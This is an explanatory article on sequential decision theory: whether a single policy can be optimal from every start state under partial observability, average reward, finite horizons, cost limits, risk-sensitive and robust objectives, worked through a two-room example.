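A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees only an observation that may fit several states. A memoryless policy chooses an action, or a probability for each action, based only on the current observation.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves that in some problems no stationary memoryless policy is best for every observation at once. It defines the value of an observation as the average value of the states that produce it, weighted by how often each occurs in the long run. The paper's example has only one real decision, and making one action more likely there raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another. The two-room example shows the same conflict between states of the underlying MDP.

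Another of their examples shows how much reward an agent can lose when it cannot tell states apart. Two states look alike, and a different action is right in each. The right action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one loses R and leaves it where it is. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that can see the state earns 10. An agent that always takes the same action earns at most 1 − 9 = −8, and one that tosses a fair coin at each step averages 0. Alternating between the two actions earns at least 8, because the agent is always right after at most one mistake. These losses grow in proportion to R, so the loss from confusing two states can be arbitrarily large.

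Randomising and keeping track of time can't improve on the best policy in a fully observed MDP, but both help here. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives the example of a maze in which two cells look alike. An agent that always makes the same move in both goes round in circles and never reaches the reward, so it has to choose at random between east and west. In a similar example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, the best memoryless policy goes east with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.6. According to the survey, finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

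Montúfar and Rauh, in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, bound how much randomness an agent needs. For any fixed start distribution and γ below 1, at least one of the best stationary memoryless policies randomises among at most k actions on any observation that fits k world states. If every observation fits only one state, as in an ordinary MDP, the agent doesn't need to randomise.

The agent can also use a clock instead of a coin. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) show in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that, for a given start distribution, an agent with limited memory loses nothing by acting deterministically if its rule may change from step to step. In the two-room example, an agent that knows it starts in A can change rooms at step 0 and stay put after that, which earns the full 18. The same plan earns only 12 from B, so even with a clock, no single policy is best from both rooms.

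### Beliefs as states

An agent with enough memory can keep a belief, which is a probability for each world state given everything it has seen and done. After each step, it uses Bayes' rule to compute a new belief from the old one, its last action and the latest observation.

Let b be the probability that the agent is in A, and suppose that it remembers its actions but never sees its rewards. Staying leaves b unchanged and changing rooms turns it into 1 − b. The expected reward is 2 − b for staying and 3 − 3b for changing. Both the reward and the next belief depend only on b and the action, so the beliefs are the states of a new MDP. Its Bellman equation has the solution:

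V(b) = the larger of 20 − 10b and 12 + 6b

Staying forever is worth 20 − 10b, and changing once and then staying is worth 12 + 6b. The two are equal at b = 1/2, so the best rule from every belief is to change rooms if b is above 1/2 and otherwise stay.

Sinha and Mahajan prove the general version for what they call an information state, which is any summary of the past that is enough to predict both the expected reward and its own next value. If an agent chooses its actions by looking one step ahead from an information state, some stationary deterministic rule does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. A belief is always an information state, but a window of the last few observations, which many learning systems use, often isn't.

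The start distribution still matters, because it supplies the agent's first belief. An agent that is certain it starts in A when it is really in B will change rooms and then stay, earning a total of 12 instead of 20. If b starts at 1/2, it stays there whatever the agent does, because the agent never receives any information about which room it is in. Every policy is then worth 15, compared with an average of 19 for an agent that can see the room. If the agent could see its rewards but not the room, the value would rise to 18.6, because all four rewards are different and the first one would reveal the room.

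Keeping a belief up to date takes a lot of computation and an exact model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks. Sinha and Mahajan therefore also study agents with cruder memories, for which the theorem fails.

### The argument against discounting

Even an agent with perfect eyesight can be unable to choose its action in each state independently. Large problems have far too many states for a separate instruction in each, so designers use function approximation, which describes the policy with a limited number of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Changing one parameter alters the agent's behaviour in many states. The forgetful agent in the two rooms is the smallest case, with m as its only parameter.

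Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting doesn't work with function approximation in continuing tasks, where a single run never ends. They start from the usual state-by-state comparison of policies, which leaves some pairs unranked. This doesn't matter if the agent can carry out every policy, because the theorem guarantees that one of them is at least as good as all the others from every state.

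With function approximation, the agent usually can't represent the policy that is best from every state, so it needs the best of those it can represent. There may be no such policy, since each one may be better than the others in some states and worse in others. An optimisation problem needs a single number for each option, so Naik and colleagues conclude that discounted control of a continuing task isn't an optimisation problem until somebody decides how much the value from each state should count.

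The two-room example supports the central step. No two values of m can be ranked, because the larger one is better from A and worse from B. The paper claims that this usually happens but does not prove it, and refers readers to Singh and colleagues for examples. A best policy still exists if the agent can represent a uniformly optimal one, or if its limits apply to each state separately, as they do for the clumsy agent.

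Naik and colleagues then reject weighting states by the start distribution, because it gives too much importance to the beginning of an endless life, and the agent may never see its start states again. Any other fixed set of weights would be extra information that someone has to give the agent. They prefer to weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run.

### Average reward

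For a given stationary policy, let d(s) be the long-run share of time the agent spends in state s, and r(s) its expected reward there. The policy's average reward is the sum of d(s)r(s) over all states. Montúfar and Rauh define d(s) as a limit of averages over time, which exists even for a policy like go-return, whose distribution over states alternates forever.

Weighting a policy's discounted values by its own shares gives its average reward divided by 1 − γ. To see why, suppose that the agent's first state is drawn from d. One step later its state still has the distribution d, because these shares don't change under the policy's own transitions. The expected reward is therefore the average reward at every step, and the discounted sum is:

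average reward × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = average reward/(1 − γ)

Go-return spends half its time in each room and earns 0 in A and 3 in B, so its average reward is 1.5. Its value is 14.21 starting from A and 15.79 starting from B. The mean of these two values is 15, which equals 1.5/0.1.

Under this weighting, the discount factor γ multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so it can't affect the ranking of policies. Naik and colleagues infer that γ is then a setting of the learning algorithm and no longer part of the goal.

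They warn that not every discounted method maximises average reward. In their example, an agent at a junction chooses between two loops of five steps each. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the right loop gives a reward of 2 on its last. The right loop has the higher average reward per step, 0.4 against 0.2, but an agent that compares discounted values at the junction prefers the left loop unless γ is above about 0.84.

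The same example shows a drawback of the weighting. At γ = 0.5, going left has a higher value than going right from every state, including those on the right loop. Yet the weighted value of going left is 0.4, while going right gets 0.8. The ranking reverses because each policy's score uses different weights, and going right keeps the agent on a loop where it is often about to collect 2. With fixed weights, a policy that is better from every state always gets the higher score.

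Average reward does not help the forgetful agent choose a policy either. For every m above 0, the agent spends half its time in each room and averages 1.5, so all these policies tie. If m is 0, the agent averages 1 starting in A and 2 starting in B, so the best policy again depends on the start state.

Naik and colleagues say that an optimal representable policy always exists under average reward, but this requires conditions on the long-run distribution. Montúfar and Rauh note that without such conditions there may be no best policy. The two rooms provide an example if each change of room reduces the reward by 1. An agent that starts in A then averages 1.5 − m for any m above 0, but only 1 at m = 0. No value of m is best, because any positive m can be improved on by a smaller one, and m = 0 is worse than any positive m below 0.5.

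### Fixing a start distribution

The simplest reply to Naik and colleagues is to choose a start distribution and maximise the average value under it. Every policy then has a single score, and Montúfar and Rauh's result implies that a best stationary memoryless policy exists. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) does this for finite MDPs and includes the start distribution in the problem's definition.

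This reply answers the claim in the paper's title, since discounted control with a given start distribution is an optimisation problem, but not the objection that the start may be a poor guide to what matters in an endless task. The choice of weights doesn't matter if the agent can follow a uniformly optimal policy. A more limited agent may have to do worse in some states to do better in others, and the weights determine which states those are. In the two-room example, raising the probability of starting in A from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the best m from 0 to 1.

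### Good choices in every state visited

Another reply is to keep Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires good decisions in whatever state the agent reaches. Thomas, Jordan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Classical Policy Gradient* that this aim can conflict with maximising value from the start, particularly when γ is small and the agent starts in only a few states.

The conflict appears in policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises an objective fastest. If the objective is discounted value from the start, the update weights a decision at step t by γ^t, so the agent learns little from its later decisions. According to Thomas and colleagues, keeping this weight leads to poor performance, and most algorithms leave it out. These algorithms still discount the rewards that follow each decision, but they give early and late decisions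 equal weight.

Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it makes two correct choices in a row. Let x and y be the probabilities of making the first and second choices correctly, each controlled by its own parameter, and let x′ and y′ be the rates at which they change with those parameters. The update is γx′y for the first parameter and xy′ for the second. If these were the slopes of one smooth function, the first would change with the second parameter at the same rate as the second changes with the first parameter. Those rates are γx′y′ and x′y′, which differ whenever γ is below 1.

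The other example leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has γ = 0 and must choose action 1 with the same probability in every state. The table shows the result of each action.

| Action | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

Action 1 is better whether the objective is the first reward alone or the total reward. But the update weights the two decisions equally and counts only the immediate reward from each. Action 2's immediate reward is 2 lower than action 1's at the first step and 4 higher at the second, so the agent learns to always choose action 2. The correct weight for the second decision is zero, and with that weight the agent would have learned to choose action 1.

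Nota and Thomas reviewed eight popular policy gradient algorithms and found that all leave out the weight γ^t, although only one of the eight original papers points this out. Their proof doesn't cover all eight algorithms in full, since some reuse old data or add other terms to the update. They acknowledge that such methods work well in practice, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

Thomas and colleagues propose a new objective for tasks that end, which averages the discounted value over all the states visited in an episode. They admit that maximising it sometimes leads to unreasonable behaviour. As with average reward, its weights on states depend on the policy, so a policy can score higher than another even though it is worse from every state. They succeeded in maximising the objective only with simple algorithms.

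### Recent choices of objective

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 avoid the conflict by removing the discount factor from the objective. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) maximises the total reward of an episode from a given start distribution. It uses γ only inside the algorithm, where a lower value makes the estimates less noisy but more biased. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, note that recent work on training language models also sets γ to 1, which most convergence proofs don't allow. Visit frequencies can be infinite when γ is 1, so their analysis replaces them with a measure based on transient states, which the agent eventually stops visiting. The same states are transient under every policy that gives each action a positive probability.

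Other researchers accept the argument for average reward. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adopts it because its pricing agents face a continuous range of states and can't represent every policy. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adds the practical point that researchers often train agents on discounted reward but judge them by total or average reward.

This change of objective makes learning harder to analyze. Proofs for discounted problems often use a start distribution that covers every state to guarantee each state some minimum weight. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for average reward, because the influence of the start fades. Its proofs instead have to control how much the long-run distribution over states shifts each time the policy changes.

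## How the result changes under other objectives

The forgetful agent had no policy that was best from both rooms, because it couldn't tell them apart. An agent with perfect sight and memory can face the same difficulty if it pursues something other than expected discounted utility. Its best action in a room may depend on how many steps have passed, on the rewards it has already collected, or on where it began. If the best action depends only on the room and the time, one time-dependent policy can still be best from every start. If it also depends on the start, the agent has to remember where it began, and under some objectives remembering the start isn't enough.

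### A run with a last step

Suppose the run in the two-room example ends after ten steps and the agent adds up its rewards without discounting. As in value iteration, the agent should go from A and stay in B until the last step, when it should stay in A or return from B. With k steps left, the best total is 2k − 1 from A and 2k + 1 from B, so ten steps earn at most 19 from A and 21 from B. No stationary policy earns these totals, because the agent has to stay in B at first and return from it at the last step. The stationary policy go-stay earns 18 from A and 20 from B.

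A single time-dependent policy earns both totals. Grand-Clément describes two ways to model a finite horizon. The agent may revisit the same states at different steps, or each step may have its own copy of the states, which the agent visits at most once. With separate copies, ten steps in two rooms give 20 states, such as "room A with four steps left". A stationary policy in this larger model is a time-dependent policy in the original one, so the theorem still applies if the modeller rescales each step's rewards to cancel the discounting.

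This depends on the last step having a fixed date. If the agent instead always looks ten steps ahead, then in B it plans to stay nine times and return on the tenth step. The tenth step is always ten steps away, so the agent never returns. It keeps revising its plan although it has learned nothing new.

### Weights that restart at every step

A similar conflict arises in an endless run if the weights on later rewards are not powers of a single number. Dewanto and Gallagher mention hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + κt) with κ positive, but these have an infinite sum. Economists often use a substitute that also drops steeply at first but has a finite sum. It gives the current reward a weight of 1 and later rewards weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the first four weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.3645.

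From step 1 onwards these weights fall by 10% per step, as they do with γ = 0.9. The agent therefore plans to follow go-stay from step 1. Go-stay will then be worth 18 from A and 20 from B, and the agent now multiplies these values by 0.45.

| Room | Action now | Reward now | 0.45 × value of next room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| A | go | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | stay | 2 | 9 | 11 |
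| B | return | 3 | 8.1 | 11.1 |

An agent in A prefers to stay now and go at the next step. At the next step, the immediate reward again has a weight of 1, so the agent again prefers to stay. If it reconsiders at every step, it always plans to go at the next one but stays in A forever. By the weights it had at the start, staying forever is worth 5.5, while its original plan is worth 9.1 and going at once is worth 9.

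The economist Robert Strotz analysed such conflicts in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). An agent can bind itself to its first plan, or it can choose the best plan among those it will later be willing to follow. Binding itself would give it the 9.1. Foresight alone doesn't change what the agent does in the two rooms. Suppose it knows that from step 1 it will always stay in A and return from B, so its rewards from then on will be worth 10 if it is in A at step 1 and 12 if it is in B. Staying in A now is worth 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.5 and going is worth 0.45 × 12 = 5.4, so it stays. In B, returning is worth 7.5 and staying 7.4, so it returns.

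The conflict comes from restarting the weights at each step. If the agent keeps the weights it had at step 0, the rewards from step 1 onward have weights 0.45, 0.405 and so on, in the same proportions as 1, 0.9 and so on, so the agent leaves A as planned. Lattimore and Hutter, in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2014), study a model in which an agent's weights can change with its age.

With weights fixed at step 0, the same plan is best from both rooms. At step 0, the agent stays if it is in A and returns to A if it is in B. From step 1 on, it goes to B if it is in A and stays if it is in B. The best plan is the same because an agent in B at step 3, for example, ranks its options the same way wherever it began. The unusual weights make the best policy non-stationary, and restarting them makes the agent inconsistent over time, but neither makes the best plan depend on the start state.

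### How patience changes the policy

Geometric discounting avoids these conflicts, but the best policy still depends on γ. In the two-room example, stay-return is best for γ below 1/2, go-stay is best for γ above 1/2, and all four policies tie at 1/2. With γ = 0.4, stay-return is worth 1.67 from A and 3.67 from B, while go-stay is worth 1.33 from A and 3.33 from B. The theorem holds for each γ separately, so for any fixed γ a single policy is best from every start state.

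Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood (1966) with showing that the range of discount factors always divides into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout. This holds because the value of a stationary policy from a given state in a finite MDP is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, such as 2γ/(1 − γ) for go-stay from A. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many points. There are also only finitely many states and stationary deterministic policies, so the ranking of the policies stops changing above some discount factor.

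A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal from every state for all discount factors from some critical value up to but not including 1. In the two-room example, this policy is go-stay and the critical value is 1/2. A sufficiently patient agent can follow such a policy without knowing its exact discount factor.

The critical value of γ can be much higher. Suppose staying in B gave a reward of only 1.01 per step and the agent couldn't return to A. Going to B would then be worth 1.01γ/(1 − γ) and staying in A would be worth 1/(1 − γ), so going would be better only for γ above about 0.99.

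### Average reward

Discounted values usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1, but an expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher trace to Blackwell's 1962 paper separates the part that grows from the part that doesn't:

value = average reward/(1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that shrinks to 0

The value of go-stay is exactly 2/(1 − γ) − 2 from A and 2/(1 − γ) from B. Its average reward is 2 from both rooms. The bias from A is −2 because the agent earns 0 instead of 2 on the step when it moves to B.

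An agent that maximises average reward still has, in every finite MDP, a stationary deterministic policy that is best from every start state. Gimbert, in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, derives this from two properties of the objective. Average reward is prefix-independent, meaning that adding or removing finitely many rewards at the beginning does not change it. It is also submixing, meaning that interleaving two sequences of rewards never gives a higher score than the better of the two. Roughly, an agent that sometimes takes one action in a state and sometimes another is interleaving two patterns of behaviour, so it could do at least as well by always taking the better action. The full proof is by induction on the number of actions.

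Discounted utility is not prefix-independent, so it needs its own proof. Gimbert also applies his theorem to objectives that do not involve sums. One of them is λ times the highest reward that recurs forever plus (1 − λ) times the lowest. In the two-room example, go-stay scores 2 for any λ. Go-return keeps earning both 3 and 0, so it scores 3λ. From both rooms, go-return is best if λ is above 2/3, and go-stay is best if λ is below 2/3.

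Because average reward is prefix-independent, it is also unaffected by any finite delay. An agent that stays in A for a million steps and then moves to B for good still averages 2. So does an agent that leaves A with a probability of 1% at each step and then stays in B. With γ = 0.9, this second agent's value from A is 10.73, compared with 18 for go-stay. As γ approaches 1, the gap approaches 99, because the agent spends an average of 99 extra steps in A and earns 1 less on each than it would in B.

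Veinott introduced a series of stricter criteria in 1969 to detect such losses, which Dewanto and Gallagher summarise. A policy is n-discount optimal if its advantage over every other stationary policy, divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ, has a limit of at least 0 from every state as γ approaches 1. For n = −1, the advantage is multiplied by 1 − γ, so the gap of 99 shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1, and both the slow agent and go-stay meet the criterion. For n = 0, the gap remains 99 and the slow agent fails. The criteria become stricter as n grows, and once n equals the number of states they are equivalent to Blackwell optimality. A Blackwell-optimal policy meets all of them from every start state.

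### A limit on cost

An agent may have to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a policy's discounted visit frequency for B, which is the expected discounted number of steps it spends in B, must not exceed 9.

From A, go-stay has a cost of exactly 9, which is within the limit, and earns 18, more than any other stationary policy. From B, its cost is 10, which is over the limit. The best stationary deterministic policy that meets the limit from B is go-return, which earns 15.79. A randomized policy that leaves B with probability 10/81 (about 12%) and always goes straight back from A has a cost of exactly 9 and earns 19.11.

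The visit frequencies of the two rooms add up to 10, so an agent that starts in B needs a visit frequency of at least 1 in A. To be in A at the next step, it has to return from B or stay in A, and either action loses 0.8 compared with the best one. The action comes one step before the visit, so a frequency of 1 in A requires a frequency of 1/0.9 for these actions. The total loss is therefore at least 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Other policies also achieve this minimum, such as leaving B with probability 1/81 at each step and then staying in A forever. An agent that counts steps instead of randomizing can do nearly as well. If it stays in B for 20 steps, then returns to A and stays there, its visit frequency in B is 8.91 and it earns 19.03.

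No stationary policy is optimal from both rooms, because it would have to always stay in B to be optimal from A and sometimes leave B to be within the limit from B. The proof of the theorem breaks down because the current room doesn't determine how much of the budget is left. An agent that starts in A with a budget of 9 uses none of it there. When it reaches B one step later, its budget is worth 9/0.9 = 10 at that step's weights, which is exactly the cost of staying in B forever. An agent that starts in B has only 9, so the two agents should act differently in B. A policy that remembers the start or keeps track of the remaining budget can be optimal from both rooms.

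Subtracting a penalty c from each reward in B would not cause this problem, because the result is an ordinary MDP and the theorem applies. For c below 8/9, go-stay is best from both rooms, and for c above 8/9, stay-return is. At exactly 8/9, every policy is optimal, however much it spends in B. The penalty therefore can't make an agent that starts in B spend exactly 9, and only the limit determines the right odds.

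*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* includes the start distribution in the problem's definition. Under continuity and growth conditions, it proves that an optimal stationary policy exists, although this policy may have to randomise. A deterministic policy is enough if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action, because the agent can then base its choices on small differences between states instead of randomising. The paper mentions inventories, investment and queue control as applications.

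When the start is random, the limit applies to the average cost over all starts, so a policy's cost can exceed the limit from one room if it is low enough from another. If A and B are equally likely, one optimal policy stays in A with probability 5/9 and never leaves B. Its cost is 8 from A and 10 from B, an average of 9, but it would break the limit if the agent always started in B.

### The chance of reaching a target

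Expected discounted utility depends only on the average of the possible totals. Suppose an agent instead maximises the probability that its discounted total is at least 2. At step 1 it reaches a state where it can take a safe reward of 1 or a gamble with equal chances of 3 and 0, and the run then ends. With γ = 0.9, the safe reward adds 0.9 to the total and the gamble adds either 2.7 or 0.

| Total on arrival | Chance of reaching 2 with the safe reward | Chance of reaching 2 with the gamble |
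|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1/2 |

An agent that arrives with 0 should gamble, and one that arrives with 1.5 should take the safe reward. An agent that maximises expected discounted utility would gamble in both cases, because the gamble's average reward is 1.5.

If one start state gives a reward of 0 at step 0 and another gives 1.5, the best action at step 1 depends on where the run began. Even a time-dependent policy can't choose the right action for both runs, because they are in the same state at the same step. The modeller can restore the theorem's conclusion by adding the amount the agent still needs to the state. At step 1 this amount is 2/0.9, or 2.22, after a reward of 0, and 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, after a reward of 1.5. This makes the model larger, because every room now has a separate version for each amount still needed.

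### Exponential utility

Another way to take account of risk is exponential utility, which makes past rewards irrelevant again. If Z is the discounted total, the agent maximises

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ)]

where θ is negative for an agent that avoids risk and positive for one that seeks it. When θ is close to 0, this is approximately the mean of Z plus θ/2 times its variance. Past rewards drop out because the exponential turns sums into products. A reward of 1.5 already in hand multiplies exp(θZ) by the same number whatever the agent does next, so it can't change which action is best.

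The agent's choices still depend on elapsed time. Rewards at step t have weight γ^t, so an agent at step t chooses as if it were starting afresh with a risk parameter of θγ^t. As t grows, this parameter shrinks towards 0 and the agent gradually becomes indifferent to risk. Discounting multiplies the mean of a future gamble by γ^t but its variance by γ^(2t), so the variance shrinks faster than the mean.

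Suppose an agent has only one state, where it chooses at every step between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. With θ = −1 and γ = 0.9, the gamble at step 0 is worth the same to the agent as a certain reward of 0.64, so it takes the certain 1. The gamble is worth 0.96 at step 6 and just over 1 at step 7. The best policy therefore takes the certain reward for the first seven steps and gambles from then on, and no stationary policy does as well.

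Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* that this pattern is general. In every finite MDP with γ below 1, an agent with exponential utility has a policy that is optimal from every start state and eventually becomes stationary. Before then, the policy may depend on the step number.

The proof starts with agents that are almost indifferent to risk. The value of each stationary policy varies smoothly enough with θ that the ranking of two policies can't keep switching as θ approaches 0. There are only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so a single one is optimal for all negative θ close enough to 0, and likewise for positive θ. In the example, always gambling is optimal for θ between about −0.48 and 0. For a more risk-averse agent, θγ^t shrinks toward 0 and enters this range after finitely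 many steps, and from then on the agent can follow that stationary policy.

An earlier paper stated the result, but Bäuerle and colleagues could not verify several steps of its proof and found that one inequality was false as written. They also pointed out that the result fails for some MDPs with countably infinite state spaces, where the agent may have to keep changing its rule forever.

### Averaging at the end or at every step

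Past rewards can be irrelevant even when the objective is not linear, as with exponential utility. *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2020) shows that the point at which the agent takes the average can also matter. The paper replaces multiplication by γ with a discount function that can treat amounts differently depending on their size or sign. This is useful because some empirical studies have found that people discount gains and losses at different rates.

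Suppose each step of delay multiplies a positive total by 0.8 and a negative one by 0.9. Two steps from now, an agent will choose between a sure loss of 0.9 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and −10. If the agent discounts every possible total back to the present before averaging, its choice depends on what it receives at step 1, as the table shows.

| Reward at step 1 | Effect of the certain loss on present value | Effect of the gamble on present value |
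|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.73 | −0.85 |
| 20 | −0.65 | −0.40 |

After a reward of 0, the agent should accept the certain loss. After a reward of 20, it should gamble, because the total from step 1 onwards is positive either way and the agent therefore multiplies it by 0.8. The best policy depends on history for the same reason as in the target example.

The agent can avoid this by averaging at every step. It first finds the average discounted value of each option one step before the choice takes effect, which is −0.81 for the certain loss and −0.5 for the gamble. It then adds the reward for that step and discounts the result again. The gamble is better whatever the agent received earlier. The 2020 paper proves that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the transitions and the discount function, this objective has a stationary policy that is optimal from every start state. The discount function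 need not shrink all distances by one fixed factor, so the proof uses a generalisation of Banach's fixed-point theorem. If the discount function simply multiplies by γ, both methods give ordinary expected discounted utility.

### Worst-case transitions

So far the agent has known the transition probabilities. A robust MDP replaces them with a set of possibilities, such as all those that fit the available data. A policy's score is its lowest expected discounted utility over the set, as if an adversary chose the transition probabilities after seeing the policy.

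Suppose each door in the two-room example sticks with some probability between 0 and 0.2. When a door sticks, the agent receives the usual reward for its action but remains in the same room. The worst case for going from A is a probability of 0.2, which delays the agent's arrival in B. The worst case for returning from B is 0, because a stuck door would keep the agent in the better room. If the adversary can choose the two probabilities separately, go-stay guarantees 17.56 from A and 20 from B, and it is still the best policy from both rooms.

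A set of transition probabilities is rectangular, or s-rectangular in Grand-Clément's terms, if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state independently. If both doors have the same lock and always the same probability of sticking, the set is not rectangular, because the adversary cannot choose 0.2 for one door and 0 for the other. Go-stay is still best in this case because it never uses the door from B.

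If the set of possible transition probabilities is rectangular, compact and convex, Grand-Clément proves that some stationary policy is best from every start. In each state, the Bellman operator now assumes the worst transitions for the agent's choice there. Rectangularity ensures that the worst cases for all the states together form one member of the set. The policy may have to randomise so that the adversary can't exploit a predictable choice. In one of his examples, the best policy takes one of its actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. If the adversary can also choose the transitions separately for each action, a deterministic policy is enough.

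Convexity matters because it limits what the agent can learn. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent in a hall chooses between two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to a room with no reward, and both rooms lead back to the hall. The agent doesn't know which door is which. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a coin each time and guarantees 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see where the door leads and then always use the better door, which guarantees 4.29. The set of possible transition models is rectangular but not convex, because it contains two possibilities and no mixture of them. A convex set would also include the case in which each door leads to either room with equal probability. In that case the agent would have nothing to learn, and no policy could guarantee more than 2.37.

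Without rectangularity, there may be no policy that is best from every start distribution. Grand-Clément gives an example with γ = 0, so only the first reward counts. The agent starts in state C or state D, and an unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1, affects the rewards in both.

| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 with probability 1 − p, otherwise 0 |
| C | 2 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
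| D | 2 | 1 with probability p, otherwise −1 |

If the agent is certain to start in C, it should take action 1, which guarantees 0 even in the worst case of p = 1. If it is certain to start in D, it should also take action 1, because any chance of taking action 2 would give a negative expected reward at p = 0. But suppose it is equally likely to start in either state. Taking action 1 in both guarantees only 0, since p may be 1. If the agent tosses a fair coin between the two actions in D, its expected reward is

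1/2 × (1 − p) + 1/2 × 1/2 × (2p − 1) = 1/4

for every p. A high p hurts the agent in C and helps it in D, so the coin toss is a hedge. The best rule for D is therefore to toss a coin if the start is random and never to do so if the agent is sure to start in D.

When the start state is certain, a policy can use memory to follow a separate plan for each start state, as in Grand-Clément's earlier construction. Memory doesn't help here, because an agent in D sees only that it is in D, not whether it could have started in C. In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is best from every state is also best for every start distribution. This fails when both states share p, because no single p is worst for both, so the worst case of the average can be better than the average of the worst cases.

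Rectangularity is also necessary to guarantee that one policy is best for every start distribution. Grand-Clément considers compact, convex sets of transition probabilities with at least two states and two actions. If such a set is not rectangular, no such policy exists for some choice of rewards and discount factor.

### The objectives side by side

The table lists what the best action may depend on under each objective, for finite MDPs and agents that can use any policy.

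| Objective | What the best action may depend on | Is one policy best from every start? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted utility with a fixed γ | current state | yes |
| Total over a fixed number of steps | current state and steps left | yes |
| Weights 1, βδ, βδ², … fixed at step 0 | current state and elapsed time | yes |
| The same weights, restarted at each step | current state and elapsed time | yes, but the agent may abandon the plan |
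| Blackwell optimality | current state | yes |
| Average reward | current state | yes |
| Discounted utility with a limit on cost | current state and start, or remaining budget | not always a stationary one |
| Chance of reaching a target | current state, elapsed time and total so far | yes, if it keeps track of the total |
| Exponential utility | current state and, for a limited time, elapsed time | yes |
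| Worst case over a rectangular, compact, convex set | current state, possibly with randomisation | yes |
| Worst case over other sets | history and start distribution | not always |

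## The case for and against this objective

So far we have assumed that the agent aims to maximise expected discounted utility. Its designer could instead start from preferences, which are judgements about which of two outcomes is better. Rewards and a discount factor can represent some preferences but not others.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out which preferences fit it.

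### Four axioms for risky choices

They build on a theorem about preferences between lotteries that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, which here are histories. The table gives the theorem's four axioms, each with a preference that breaks it.

| Axiom | Requirement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent ranks any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. | A judge has no view on whether a more just or a more merciful sentence is better. |
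| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. | A diner prefers fish to pasta, pasta to curry and curry to fish. |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, keeps their ranking. | An agent has to keep its average cost within a limit. |
| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. | A passenger would accept no added risk of a crash, however small, to arrive sooner. |

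Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can give each history a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the scale and the zero point of these numbers are arbitrary.

A passenger who prefers arriving early to arriving late, but would rather arrive late than accept any chance of crashing in order to arrive early, violates continuity. The axiom requires some mixture of arriving early and crashing to be exactly as good as arriving late. Bowling and colleagues mention weaker sets of axioms that economists have studied, including one that drops completeness and another that drops continuity and gives utility several dimensions.

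Independence fails under the limit in the two-room example, where the agent starts in B and its discounted frequency of visits to B must not exceed 9. Stay-stay is worth 20 but has a frequency of 10, which breaks the limit, so the agent prefers go-return, which is worth 15.79 and has a frequency of 5.26. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent follows the policy it chose or stay-return, which is worth 12 and has a frequency of 1. Choosing stay-stay now gives an average frequency of 5.5, which is within the limit. Its average value is 16, compared with 13.89 for go-return, so the agent now prefers stay-stay.

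If the coin then selects stay-stay and the limit applies afresh, the agent will want to switch to go-return. Bowling and colleagues consider this harder to defend than the failure of independence itself, because the agent judges a plan partly by an alternative that is no longer possible.

### Expected utility without discounting

The four axioms justify maximising expected utility, but they don't require utility to be a discounted sum. For example, an agent that maximises its chance of reaching a discounted total of 2 satisfies all four. Its utility is 1 for every history that reaches the target and 0 for the rest, yet its best action in a given state depends on how much it has already collected.

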